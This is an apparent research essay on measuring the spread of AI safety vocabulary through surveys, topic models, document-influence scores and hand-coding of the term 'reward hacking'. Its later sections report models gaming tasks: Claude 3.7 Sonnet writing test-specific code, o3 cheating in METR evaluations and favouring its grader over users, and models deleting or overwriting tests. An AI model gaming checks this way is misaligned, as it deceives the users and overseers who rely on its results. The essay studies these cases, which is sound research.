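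The effect also applies to authors. One such paper reclassifies a pure ethics author as mixed, which excludes that author's collaborations from the 83.1 percent figure. Safety vocabulary could therefore spread widely through the ethics community without shrinking the measured gap, because the people who adopted it would no longer be counted as pure ethics authors.

Removing the two terms from the list and labelling everything again would help, though related words such as "Goodhart's law" would still make the same papers more likely to be labelled as safety. Assigning the labels without using later vocabulary is better. A researcher could sort authors by what they published before the term appeared, or by where they publish, since the data include two conferences devoted to ethics, and then count how many people with an ethics label went on to use the term. "Goal misgeneralization" is an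 easier case because it is not one of the 114 keywords.

### Whether researchers know the words

Papers show only the terms people chose to write down. A survey can also find people who know a term but never use it.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew eight concepts. About two-thirds of the experts were academics and 9 percent were safety researchers. The table gives the share of experts, for each concept, who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

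| Concept | Academics | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 26% | 43% |

The last two are ordinary machine learning concepts, and they make the gap look less dramatic, because more than 40 percent of the respondents knew at most the name of a standard idea from their own field. The survey's abstract also overstates the ignorance. It says 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation.

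Field did not ask about reward hacking, specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. The nearest term in the survey is "scalable oversight", another of the five problems on the 2016 agenda. More than eight years later, most respondents knew at most its name. Being on a prominent agenda evidently does not make a term common knowledge, but this is weak evidence about "reward hacking", because people who train models see for themselves what that term describes. Only about one in ten invitees took part, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, in which case true familiarity was lower than the survey found.

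An older survey found greater familiarity because its question was easier. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that only 3 percent of machine learning researchers were "not familiar at all" with AI safety, and 15 percent were "very familiar". The question described safety broadly, as work that makes systems more robust and trustworthy, among other things. Many people could recognise that description without knowing any terms from the alignment literature.

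A survey designed to trace terms would ask whether people first came across each one in a paper, on a forum, through a colleague or in the news. It could also include a made-up term to find out how many respondents claim to know it.

### From forum posts into papers

Some papers record how a term moved from one community to another. The forum posts by Hubinger and Mikulik contributed to the term "objective robustness failure", and through it to the work on goal misgeneralization. Roytburg and Miller cite a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, when they mention outer and inner alignment. Field took his survey's definition of artificial general intelligence from "STEM-capable AI", a term he credits to Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used it in a post on the institute's website.

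These are better evidence than any graph showing that one community used a term first, because the author names the source. They also show that a term may not move far. Field ran his survey during an AI safety fellowship, so he was using Bensinger's term close to the community where it began. Most safety papers now come from outside the established safety organisations, and those papers are the ones to search for forum posts cited beside the term, because such a citation shows an outside author naming its source.

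## Measuring influence with topic models

Most authors leave no record of where they found a term, but researchers can still check whether a field's language moved towards that of a particular paper after it came out. Topic models help because they follow thousands of words at once instead of a single phrase. Meng and colleagues used a topic model to find catchphrases, and Shi and colleagues used one to compare papers with grants. A more ambitious kind of topic model gives each paper a "document influence" score, based on how well its words predict later changes in a topic. If the score did measure influence, anyone could apply it to the 2016 agenda without citation data.

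### Topics as lists of probabilities

A topic is a probability distribution over words. It assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. In one topic, "reward" might have a probability of 0.05, "agent" 0.04 and "galaxy" close to 0. A person might look at the most likely words and label this topic "reinforcement learning", but the label is not part of the model.

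The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. It treats every document as a mixture of topics, as if its author had written it like this:

1. Choose what share of the document each topic gets, such as 70 percent reinforcement learning and 30 percent image generation.
2. For each word, pick a topic at random according to those shares.
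3. Pick a word at random according to that topic's probabilities.

If "reward" has a probability of 0.05 in the first topic and 0.001 in the second, the chance that any given word of this document is "reward" is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0353. People don't write this way, but the model is useful because software can work backwards from real documents, searching for the topics and shares that best account for their words. The model doesn't use word order, so it treats "reward hacking" as one "reward" and one "hacking" unless someone joins the two words beforehand.

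Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, used LDA to trace the history of computational linguistics. They fitted 100 topics to about 12,500 papers from the field's online archive, the ACL Anthology. They judged only 36 of the topics relevant, so they picked seed words for 10 more and ran the model again with these 46 as a starting point. For each year from 1978 to 2006, they then averaged each topic's share across that year's papers.

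Hall and colleagues found that the topic they labelled "probabilistic models" began to rise around 1988. To find out why, they looked at the ten papers from that year that scored highest on this topic and a related one. Six were about speech or came from people who had already published on speech recognition, a branch of engineering that had used statistics early. They concluded that speech researchers were an important route by which statistical methods entered the field. This conclusion is persuasive because it rests on who wrote the papers, and the topic curve served only to help find them.

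Their inference that the COLING conference was more open to new ideas than its rival, ACL, is weaker. It rests on five of the ten papers having appeared at COLING and only one at ACL, but COLING was traditionally the larger conference, so it would have had more of the ten by chance.

Topic curves have the same faults as term counts. The share of speech recognition rose sharply between 1989 and 1994 because the archive includes a series of speech workshops that ran in exactly those years. The share of semantics fell steeply from 1978 to 2001, but the shares of all topics add up to 1, so a topic's share can fall while the number of papers about it grows.

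### Topics that drift

LDA does not use documents' dates. A dynamic topic model divides the documents into periods and lets each topic's word probabilities change from one period to the next. Blei and Lafferty (2006), in *Dynamic Topic Models*, motivate this with two articles from the journal *Science*. "The Brain of Professor Laborde", from 1903, may belong to the same line of research as a 1991 article on the brain's map of movement, although neuroscience had changed greatly by then.

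In each topic, every word *v* has a weight *β*(*v*, *t*) in period *t*. To get the word's probability, one takes exp(*β*) and divides it by the sum of exp(*β*) over all words. The weights change by small random steps:

*β*(*v*, *t* + 1) = *β*(*v*, *t*) + noise

Blei and Lafferty fitted 20 topics that change over time to 30,000 *Science* articles, 250 from each of 120 years. In their tests, the model always predicted the next year's articles from the earlier ones better than models with fixed topics did.

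Dynamic topic models penalise large changes from one year to the next, which is a drawback for studying sudden changes. Hall and colleagues avoided them for this reason. In such a model, a name that catches on within a few months would look like a gradual trend.

The standard dynamic model also has the same number of topics in every period, so a topic can cover years before its subject existed. One model of physics papers, described below, has a topic that its makers labelled "Quantum Computing". Nobody worked on quantum computing in 1920, but the model has to assign word probabilities to every topic for that year, and the most probable words for this one were "current", "potential" and "voltage". In 2014 "current" was still first, followed by "tunneling" and "transport", and "quantum" was seventh. A topic labelled "AI safety" would similarly extend back to papers that had nothing to do with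 safety. *Timeline* (2012) presents a dynamic model in which topics can appear and disappear, which would suit a young field better.

### Papers that push a topic

In a dynamic topic model the drift is random. Gerrish and Blei (2010), in *A Language-based Approach to Measuring Scholarly Impact*, proposed that some of it comes from particular papers. In their document influence model, the words of an influential paper push the topic towards themselves in the next period:

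*β*(*v*, *t* + 1) = *β*(*v*, *t*) + exp(−*β*(*v*, *t*)) × Σ *ℓ*(*d*) *n*(*d*, *v*) + noise

- *β*(*v*, *t*) is the weight of word *v* in the topic in period *t*, as before.
- *n*(*d*, *v*) is how often paper *d*, from period *t*, uses the word. With several topics, only the uses that the model assigns to this topic count.
- *ℓ*(*d*) is the paper's influence score in this topic. A paper with a score of zero has no effect on the next period.
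- Σ adds up the contributions of all papers from period *t*.
- exp(−*β*(*v*, *t*)) makes the push stronger for rare words than for common ones.
- The noise is a random number, with a mean of 0 and a variance of *σ*², for drift that no paper explains.

To illustrate one step, suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and their probabilities in the topic are 0.5 for "reward", 0.4 for "wireheading" and 0.1 for "hacking". The period's only paper uses the phrase "reward hacking" five times and has an influence score of 0.01. If each word's weight *β* is the logarithm of its probability, exp(−*β*) is 1 divided by that probability. The push on "hacking" is then 1/0.1 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.5, and the push on "reward" is 1/0.5 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.1.

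| Word (invented example) | Probability now | Uses in the paper | Push | exp(new weight) | Probability next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward | 0.50 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.553 | 0.49 |
| wireheading | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.36 |
| hacking | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | 1.117 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the probabilities without the noise. The probability of "hacking" rises by half. The probability of "wireheading" falls although no paper argued against it, and even that of "reward" falls slightly despite its upward push, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

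The influence scores aren't known in advance, so the software estimates them from the papers with what amounts to a linear regression. The regression uses the words in one period's papers to explain how the topic changed by the next period. A paper gets a high score if it used words that soon became more common.

Relying only on the text is also the method's main weakness. If two papers from the same period had exactly the same words, the regression would give them the same score, even if everybody read one and nobody read the other. Two teams that meet the same problem independently may also describe it alike, and the score can't distinguish this common cause from influence.

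In a 20-topic model of 34,418 documents from the journal *Nature*, the highest influence score went to "How to be Overtaken by Success", a short 1969 column about a debate on an American bill to fund postgraduate education. Three years later, Congress made the National Science Foundation responsible for science education at all levels. Gerrish and Blei call the column prescient, which seems right, but it didn't necessarily cause the change it foresaw in what people discuss. The debate in Congress is a more likely cause of both the column and the later vocabulary.

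### How well the scores match citations

Gerrish and Blei checked the scores against citation counts using rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation reached 0.37 in computational linguistics (with five topics), 0.28 for *Nature* and 0.20 for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. When they shuffled the documents' dates and fitted the model again, the highest correlation in any of the three collections was 0.018. So the match with citations doesn't come from features that shuffling leaves unchanged, such as a paper's length. But shuffling would remove the effect of a common cause as well as the effect of real influence, so it can't distinguish between them.

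They also tried a much simpler score. For each word in a paper, they divided its frequency after the paper's publication by its frequency before, then averaged these ratios over the paper. This gave correlations of 0.26 for *Nature* and 0.20 for the other two collections. The full model did much better only in computational linguistics. Anyone with yearly word counts can compute the simple score in an afternoon, so it would be sensible to try it before the full model.

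*Measuring discursive influence across scholarship* (Gerow, Hu and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to estimate how much of a paper's influence comes from who wrote it and where it appeared. A paper's expected score in a topic is the sum of separate effects for its authors, their institutions and the venue, but its actual score can differ depending on the paper's words. The effects are specific to each topic, so a journal can raise a paper's influence in one topic and lower it in another.

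They fitted the model to two large collections. The first came from the American Physical Society's archive of 509,007 abstracts, of which they kept 251,382 after dropping papers whose authors or institutions appeared too rarely to estimate an effect. The second was a sample of 428,034 full texts from JSTOR, a digital archive of journals from many disciplines. They also compared their version of the model with the original on computational linguistics papers.

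| Collection | Topics | Correlation with citations, original model | Correlation with citations, extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics | 10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| | 20 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| | 50 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | 75 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Physics | 37 | not reported | 0.32 |
| JSTOR | 53 | not reported | below 0.17 |

These correlations are weak. Squaring them gives the share of variation in citation ranks associated with influence ranks, about 8 percent for the correlation of 0.28, 10 percent for physics and less than 3 percent for JSTOR. The JSTOR figure may be low partly because its disciplines have very different citation habits and because other documents in the collection cited only 29 percent of the sample.

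A weak correlation with citations does not by itself mean the method failed, since citations are an imperfect measure too and a text-based score would be pointless if it only reproduced them. But the correlation would also be weak if the scores were mostly noise. The improvement from 0.22 to 0.28 is hard to interpret as well, because famous authors and prominent venues attract citations regardless of how much a paper changes the language of its field.

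### What authors and venues add

Authors, institutions and venues had modest effects overall, averaging no more than 15 percent of the total influence in each topic, so most of a typical score came from the text. Some individual effects were large and plausible. The physicist Edward Witten's name was associated with higher influence in string theory, and *Physical Review D*, a journal for particle physics and cosmology, raised the scores of papers in those subjects. Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the transistor was invented, had the second-strongest effect of any institution in physics.

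Nobel laureates had clearly more positive effects than other authors. Gerow and colleagues say that winning the prize boosts influence, but the model can't compare a laureate's papers from before and after the prize because it gives each author one effect per topic for the whole period. The prize-winning work may explain the effect better than the fame that followed.

The first documents in a collection get high influence scores simply because they come first, as Gerow and colleagues acknowledge in their *Supporting Information for Measuring Discursive Influence Across Scholarship*. William Duane topped the list of the most influential authors in physics in part because he used the word "absorption" four times in the abstract of a 1919 paper. The collection starts in 1918, so the model has almost no earlier papers in which the word could have appeared. When they analysed single papers, Gerow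 and colleagues left out the early years, up to 1942 in physics.

A collection of AI safety papers from 2016 onwards would have the same problem. The agenda would be among the first documents and would get credit for all the vocabulary it inherited, including "wireheading" and "Goodhart's law". The collection should start many years before the origin paper.

### Cited heavily but scored low

The Penn Treebank is a collection of about 4.5 million words of English text in which annotators marked the grammar of each sentence. The 1993 paper that introduced it was the most cited in Gerrish and Blei's sample of computational linguistics papers, but its influence score ranked only 2,569th of 7,561. The paper describes the annotation work mostly in conventional language, so later authors could use the treebank for decades without adopting any of its vocabulary. The second most cited paper, on statistical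 methods for machine translation, ranked sixth in influence because it used vocabulary, such as "alignment", that later spread through its topic.

Critical comments fall into the same group for a different reason. When Gerow and colleagues divided the physics papers at the median of citations and the median of influence, 54 percent of comments and replies had many citations and low influence, and only 6 percent had few citations and high influence. A refutation can end a line of research, and researchers cite it to explain why they abandoned that line. But it rarely introduces new terms, and a topic model can't detect the papers that researchers decided not to write because of it.

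In a comment on Klein's blog post *Using Content Analysis to Measure Scholarly Impact* (2010), which introduced Gerrish and Blei's method to economists, a reader immediately objected that the method rewards neologisms. In AI safety, if "goal misgeneralization" displaced "objective robustness failure", a model that included both terms would attribute influence to the papers that used the new name early. A paper could therefore score high even if it only renamed an old problem. A widely used test of whether agents cheat could change how every laboratory trains its models and still score low if it described cheating in familiar words.

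In the opposite group, with high influence and few citations, the method could find something that citations miss. Gerow and colleagues report that this group contains many papers by authors who moved between subjects, and argue that citations favour people who stay in one field. They concede in their supplement that the way the score is calculated produces part of this pattern. A paper's influence is a sum over topics, so a paper that touches many topics has more chances to add to it.

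### A topic without the paper

An influence score is a single number for the whole period after a paper's publication. Gerow and colleagues also wanted to know when a paper had its effect, so they estimated "how different future topics would have been without it". The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the fitted topic in some later year.
2. Subtract the paper's own words in that topic, multiplied by its influence score, and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.
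3. Measure how much the topic with the paper differs from the topic without it, using a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

In the three-word example, the subtraction takes 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 from both "reward" and "hacking". After rescaling, "hacking" falls from 0.15 to 0.11, close to its original 0.10.

The figure of 0.11 comes from removing one estimated term from an equation. It doesn't measure how popular the word would have been if nobody had written the paper, because that depends on what other authors would have written. Two different histories could have produced the same data. In one, nobody else would have thought of the phrase, and without the paper "hacking" would have stayed at 0.10. In the other, a second team was about to publish the same phrase and dropped it when the first paper came out, so "hacking" would have reached 0.15 anyway. The published papers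 are the same in both histories, so the fitted model is also the same, and the subtraction gives 0.11 both times.

Deleting the paper from the collection and refitting the model would not solve this, because the later papers would still contain the words their authors chose after reading the deleted one. Gerow and colleagues call their estimate conservative because it overlooks how a change in one year carries over into later years. The estimate is conservative in the first history, where every later use depends on the paper. In the second history it is too high, because another paper would have taken this one's place. Finding out which history is closer to the truth requires a design that directly estimates the counterfactual, with evidence from outside the fitted model.

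If a paper's contribution suddenly grows, the topic must have changed, because the amount subtracted consists of the paper's words and its fixed score and is the same in every later year. For example, Philip Wallace's 1947 paper on the structure of graphite made a modest contribution to most physics topics until 2001, when its contribution to the "Materials" topic jumped. Three years later, physicists isolated graphene, a single layer of graphite, and citations of Wallace's paper rose sharply. The jump shows that the topic's vocabulary had changed in a way that made his words matter more, but it doesn't show that anyone had just read his paper.

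### Choices that change the result

Somebody who fits one of these models has to make several decisions, and the ranking of papers can depend on them.

The number of topics matters most. Gerow and colleagues fitted their model to the same computational linguistics papers with different numbers of topics and compared the influence scores. The correlation was 0.76 between the scores from 10 and 20 topics, but only 0.26 between those from 1 and 100, so a paper near the top of one ranking could be far down the other. They chose 37 topics for physics and 53 for JSTOR by first fitting 500 simple topics and counting how many appeared in a substantial share of documents. Using any such rule is better than trying several numbers and keeping the one that ranks a favoured paper first, and reporting the paper's rank for a range of numbers is better still.

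*Continuous Time Dynamic Topic Models* (2012) points out that the length of the periods largely determines the model's resolution. In the influence model, a paper can affect only later periods, so with yearly periods two papers from the same year can't influence each other. The two papers that credit each other over goal misgeneralization both date from 2022, so a yearly model would miss any influence between them. Quarterly periods would help, but each would contain fewer papers, making the estimates less reliable.

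Vocabulary choices can remove the terms being studied before the model runs. Blei and Lafferty dropped every word that occurred fewer than 25 times and stemmed the rest, which would merge "hacking", "hacks" and "hacked". Gerow and colleagues added the 5,000 most strongly associated word pairs to their physics vocabulary before filtering it, but used only single words for JSTOR. A single-word vocabulary has no entry for "reward hacking". A study of particular terms should first join the words of every name in the term family (as in "reward_hacking") and exempt the joined terms from the filters.

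Most of these programs start from random values, so two runs on the same texts can give different topics. The influence scores seem fairly robust to this. In tests by Gerow and colleagues, a new random start changed the scores by about 4 percent, and scores from runs that each left out a random fifth of the documents correlated at about 0.83.

Repeated runs are necessary, but agreement between them does not prove that the topics are correct. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated 50 artificial collections from ten topics they had specified in advance, and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. The topics from different runs generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones. The agenda's rank is worthless if it changes from run to run, but a stable rank may still be wrong because a model can make the same mistake every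 time.

### Rare phrases in broad topics

Even with a good vocabulary, a rare phrase can be hard to detect within a broad topic. In a hypothetical collection of 50,000 papers with 5,000 words each, or 250 million words, a model with 100 topics would average 2.5 million words per topic. If 40 papers used "goal misgeneralization" 15 times each, those 600 uses would make up 0.024 percent of an average topic. The phrase could triple in frequency and still be far from the topic's ten most likely words, and the topic's share of the literature would hardly change. Keeping every rare word in the vocabulary would not solve this for the influence model, because exp(−*β*) is largest for the rarest words, so a few chance uses could dominate a paper's score.

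Existing maps of the field are coarse in this way. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a survey in which Kirchner and colleagues sorted the alignment literature into five clusters. One of them, agent alignment, covers systems that learn to carry out complex actions, usually through reinforcement learning. The boat and the CoinRun agent would probably both belong there, so the map could not show whether researchers had learned to tell the two failures apart. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used a topic map of its own papers to draw up categories, but found the map too general for detailed analysis without reading the papers as well.

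Newer topic models use embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts or words with similar meanings close together. *The Dynamic Embedded Topic Model* (Dieng, Ruiz and Blei, 2019) describes a model in which each topic has a position among the words, and a word's probability depends on how well the two positions match. A word that occurs too seldom for a reliable estimate of its own can therefore get a sensible probability from its neighbours. On three collections, including abstracts from computational linguistics, the model predicted the missing parts of documents better than the older dynamic model and took much less time to fit.

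A model that places "reward hacking", "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" close together can track an idea that goes by many names, and may turn up a name that nobody had thought to search for. It is less suited to studying which name people used, because it blurs the differences between the names. Programs that group whole documents by their embeddings can also produce different groups from one run to the next. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard versions often reach an agreement of only about 0.72 between runs, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

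For a single term, measuring changes in words makes more sense than measuring changes in topics. In *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence*, Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein (2022) identify words that have become more frequent or changed their meaning, then estimate how much each paper's use of them raises the chance of later uses. The influence they measured in a paper's first two years helped predict its citations over the next three years. A forecast can succeed without any influence, though, because when a problem is about to become urgent, later papers will use the same words as an early paper on it, and the early paper will also be cited.

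Topic models may be more useful for setting the denominator, the number of papers in the relevant field, than for tracking the term itself. Instead of defining the field by keywords, one can count the papers in which a reinforcement learning topic has at least, say, a 20 percent share, and calculate what fraction use "goal misgeneralization". The term has to be excluded from the text before the model is fitted, as it would be from a keyword list.

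## Checking whether the word still means the same thing

Yearly counts, propagation scores and topic models all treat "reward hacking" in a paper from 2017 and "reward hacking" in a paper from 2026 as the same term with the same meaning. But terms can change their meaning as they spread. If most recent papers use the phrase for something the 2016 agenda did not describe, a count of the phrase exaggerates how far the agenda's idea has spread. (The opposite problem, one idea under several names, needs other tests.)

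### Two senses of reward hacking

The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two meanings of the term. In "misspecified-reward exploitation" (the training sense, for short), reinforcement learning teaches a model behaviour that scores highly under the reward function but that its developers never wanted to reward, as with the boat in the lagoon. In "task gaming" (the task sense), a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests its code has to pass.

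A reader can usually recognise task gaming from the prompt and the answer. To recognise reward hacking in the training sense, the reader also needs to know which reward function the developers used, because the same behaviour could be reward hacking in one model and an accident in another. The training sense is the original one. Both Amodei and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of an objective that the system optimises.

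The two often coincide. Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when working on users' tasks, sometimes wrote code that worked only for the particular cases in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* recounts that Anthropic attributed this at least partly to training that had rewarded the same behavior.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a misspecified reward that did not lead the model to cheat at a task. OpenAI had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that personality turned out to favour answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to get a higher reward than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins.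 The post never uses the phrase "reward hacking", so a search for that phrase would miss this case.

Task gaming can also occur without a misspecified reward. The post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, reports that a model became more likely to cheat on coding tests even though every outcome in its training data had the correct label. The team used a form of context distillation, which means training a model on answers it gave under a different prompt. The reasoning that came with those answers may explain the result, since half of it mentioned a test case and 32 percent included a stated intention to pass the tests.

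### Who uses which sense

Both senses are in current use. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a small test environment for studying how reward hacking emerges, uses the training sense, in which the model optimizes exactly what its developers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses the same sense. In its experiments, researchers trained a model to explain decisions and scored the explanations with flawed checking programs. One program checked only whether the cited features were enough to justify the decision, and the model learned to cite eight when three were enough. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, used "reward hacking" for the problem in training and "cheating" for the problem in evaluations.

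*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the task sense. METR found that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on another set, where the model could see the whole scoring function. METR explains in a footnote, quoted by a commenter on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, that it follows the common habit of using the phrase for any cheating, although the model receives no reward for its score in these evaluations. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, likewise measures exploits by finished models that use tools. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the "Note on reward hacking" under task-based evaluations, which suggests that it also uses the task sense.

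Other writers use the phrase for both. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, applies it to the boat, the goblins and cheating on tests. He also includes an image classifier that learned to recognise hospitals with many pneumonia patients instead of pneumonia, although it was not trained by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, states that the term covers several mechanisms, including exploiting learned rewards and manipulating test environments. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking differently, into flawed rewards and environments with bugs, but describes the boundary as fuzzy.

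Some papers define the term in one sense and illustrate it in the other. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting misspecified reward functions, but one of the works it cites for the term is a study of models that cheated at chess, which involved no training. The criminology paper *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites the 2016 agenda and the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, then moves on to a benchmark of coding agents that cheat on impossible tasks. In a citation database, this would look like a direct link from the agenda to criminology, even though the term's meaning shifts within a single paragraph.

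### One term or two

In 2025, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asked in *steve2152's Shortform* why everyone was calling o3's lying and cheating "reward hacking". The examples came from people using the finished model, which gets no reward. Perhaps o3 had learned to cheat by cheating in training, but nobody outside OpenAI knew that. Training that made cheating impossible could also have made the model ruthless about reaching its goals, and that ruthlessness could have led it to cheat later. After another user quoted Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Byrnes became more sympathetic to the idea that reward hacking in training had caused o3's behaviour. He still thought a customer was wrong to say that the model "reward-hacked" by editing a test.

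The practical argument for two terms is that the problems may need different remedies. If task gaming comes from bad rewards, developers can fix the rewards. If it comes from something else, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests working on the model's disposition, for example by making it more willing to admit defeat. When both problems share a name, people are more likely to assume the first cause without checking.

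In the same thread, a user called Kei defended the broad usage, arguing that people need a name for unwanted behaviour that scores well, whether or not it happened in training. Suppose an engineer builds a test and a model passes it by a trick. Under the narrow definition, the engineer can't tell whether this was reward hacking without knowing whether the score was used in training. Outsiders rarely learn that about commercial models, so they couldn't use the term for most of what they see.

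Evidence that the two phenomena are connected is another reason to use a single term. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks 32 to 170 percent more often. But this doesn't show that the rewards were faulty, and the paper doesn't establish whether the models had practised cheating or had generalised from honest reasoning.

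The distinction would also be less clear in a model that cares about reward itself, because exploiting its training would be another way of cheating on a task. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* says that nobody had yet observed such a model. Rogero has since reported an experiment in which o3 increasingly favoured its grader over its users during training, so the paper's point is now less reassuring.

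Both sides can appeal to the older literature. DeepMind's 2020 definition of specification gaming does not mention training, and its example of a student who copies homework fits the broad reading. Byrnes replied that in the classic examples, such as the boat, some objective does score the behaviour highly.

Rauno Arike proposed a compromise in the thread, keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" for both senses. Kei conceded that this might be best. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, whose first author is Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, presumably the same person, makes nearly the same split and has a footnote on the two uses of "reward hacking". The split is clearly better for historical work, whatever people choose to say in future, because a researcher who has counted the senses separately can add them together, but would have to go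 back to the papers to separate a combined count.

### Coding a sample by hand

The kind of random yearly sample that helps to check citations can also show how common each sense is, if people assign each paper a code. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw the sample, for example 100 papers from each year, or all of them if there are fewer.
2. Write a codebook that defines each sense and says what to do in difficult cases.
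3. Have two people code the same papers independently, without seeing each other's answers or, if possible, the year.
4. Calculate how far they agree beyond chance. If agreement is poor, revise the codebook and test it on new papers.
5. Settle the remaining disagreements, then multiply each year's shares by that year's count.

A codebook for "reward hacking" could look like this:

| Code | When to use it | Example |
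|---|---|---|
| Training | The system exploits a reward that developers train it on | *Countdown-Code* |
| Task | The system cheats on a task or test, whether or not anyone trained it on the score | METR |
| Both | The passage deliberately covers both | Rogero |
| Other | The passage has a clear meaning that fits neither sense | *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* |
| Unclear | The mention is too brief to tell | The phrase in a bare list of risks |

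The code "other" is necessary for uses like the one in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies systems that generate several answers and pick the one that a proxy reward model scores highest. With enough answers to choose from, the pick can get worse by the true standard while its proxy score improves. The harm comes from the selection, not from training the model on that score or from the model cheating.

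The codebook should also specify what takes precedence when a paper is inconsistent. One reasonable rule is that an explicit definition outranks the examples, which puts Africa and Ting under "training". Another is to code how authors use the word, not what they believe caused the behaviour. For example, METR suspects that models learned to cheat in training but applies the word to any cheating.

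Even a careful definition can exclude cases it should cover. Byrnes imagined a user who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat" and gets back code with the tests deleted. If the codebook defined the task sense as satisfying the letter of an instruction, this case would not qualify, because the model broke the instruction. A definition that used the word "cheats" would include it. People also tend to rely on intuition for the training sense. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* describes reward hacking as something "you kind of know it when you see it", but two coders relying on intuition may not identify it in the same papers.

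The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each code. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on every paper and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

In an invented test with only two codes, both coders put 60 of 100 papers under "training" and 40 under "task", and they agree on 80 papers. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so kappa is 0.28/0.48, or 0.58. If both coders instead put 90 papers under "training" and still agree on 80, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. They would have done slightly better by assigning the codes at random in the same proportions. This problem can arise in a term's early years, when nearly all papers may use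 one sense and raw agreement can look high by chance alone.

### From shares to counts

In another invented example, the number of papers using a term rises from 100 to 1,000, while the share using it in its original sense falls from 90 to 30 percent.

| Invented example | First year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the term | 100 | 1,000 | 10-fold |
| Share in the original sense | 90% | 30% | |
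| Papers in the original sense | 90 | 300 | 3.3-fold |
| Papers only in other senses | 10 | 700 | 70-fold |

The number of papers using the word grew tenfold, but the number using it in its original sense grew only about 3.3-fold, accounting for 210 of the 900 additional papers. If the field's output grew fourfold over the same period, the word appeared in a much larger share of papers, but the share using its original sense fell.

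If the coders read only a sample of the later year's papers, the figure of 300 is an estimate. Suppose they read 100 and found 30 that use the term in its original sense. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing sampling error in a share, then runs from about 22 to 40 percent. That is between 219 and 396 papers, or growth of 2.4-fold to 4.4-fold. The first year's count has no sampling error if the coders read all 100 of that year's papers.

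Papers coded "both" count towards each sense, so the shares can add up to more than 100 percent. Unclear papers need their own row. Leaving them out assumes they divide like the rest, which is doubtful, because people who mention a term in passing may have only a loose idea of what it means.

### Extending the coding with a language model

Two people can code a few hundred papers, and a language model can code the rest. The model should receive the codebook and the passage around each use of the term, and return a code with the words that justify it, so that a person can check the justification quickly.

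The model needs a test on papers that people have already coded and that played no part in writing its instructions. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because errors can distort a trend even if they are equally frequent every year. Suppose that the model correctly recognises 90 percent of the papers in the original sense, but also assigns 20 percent of the others to it. In the example above, it would report these shares:

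- First year: 0.9 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 83%
- Later year: 0.9 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 41%

The original sense would appear to grow from 83 papers to 410, almost fivefold instead of 3.3-fold. If the error rates are known, the correction is simple:

true share = (reported share − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2)

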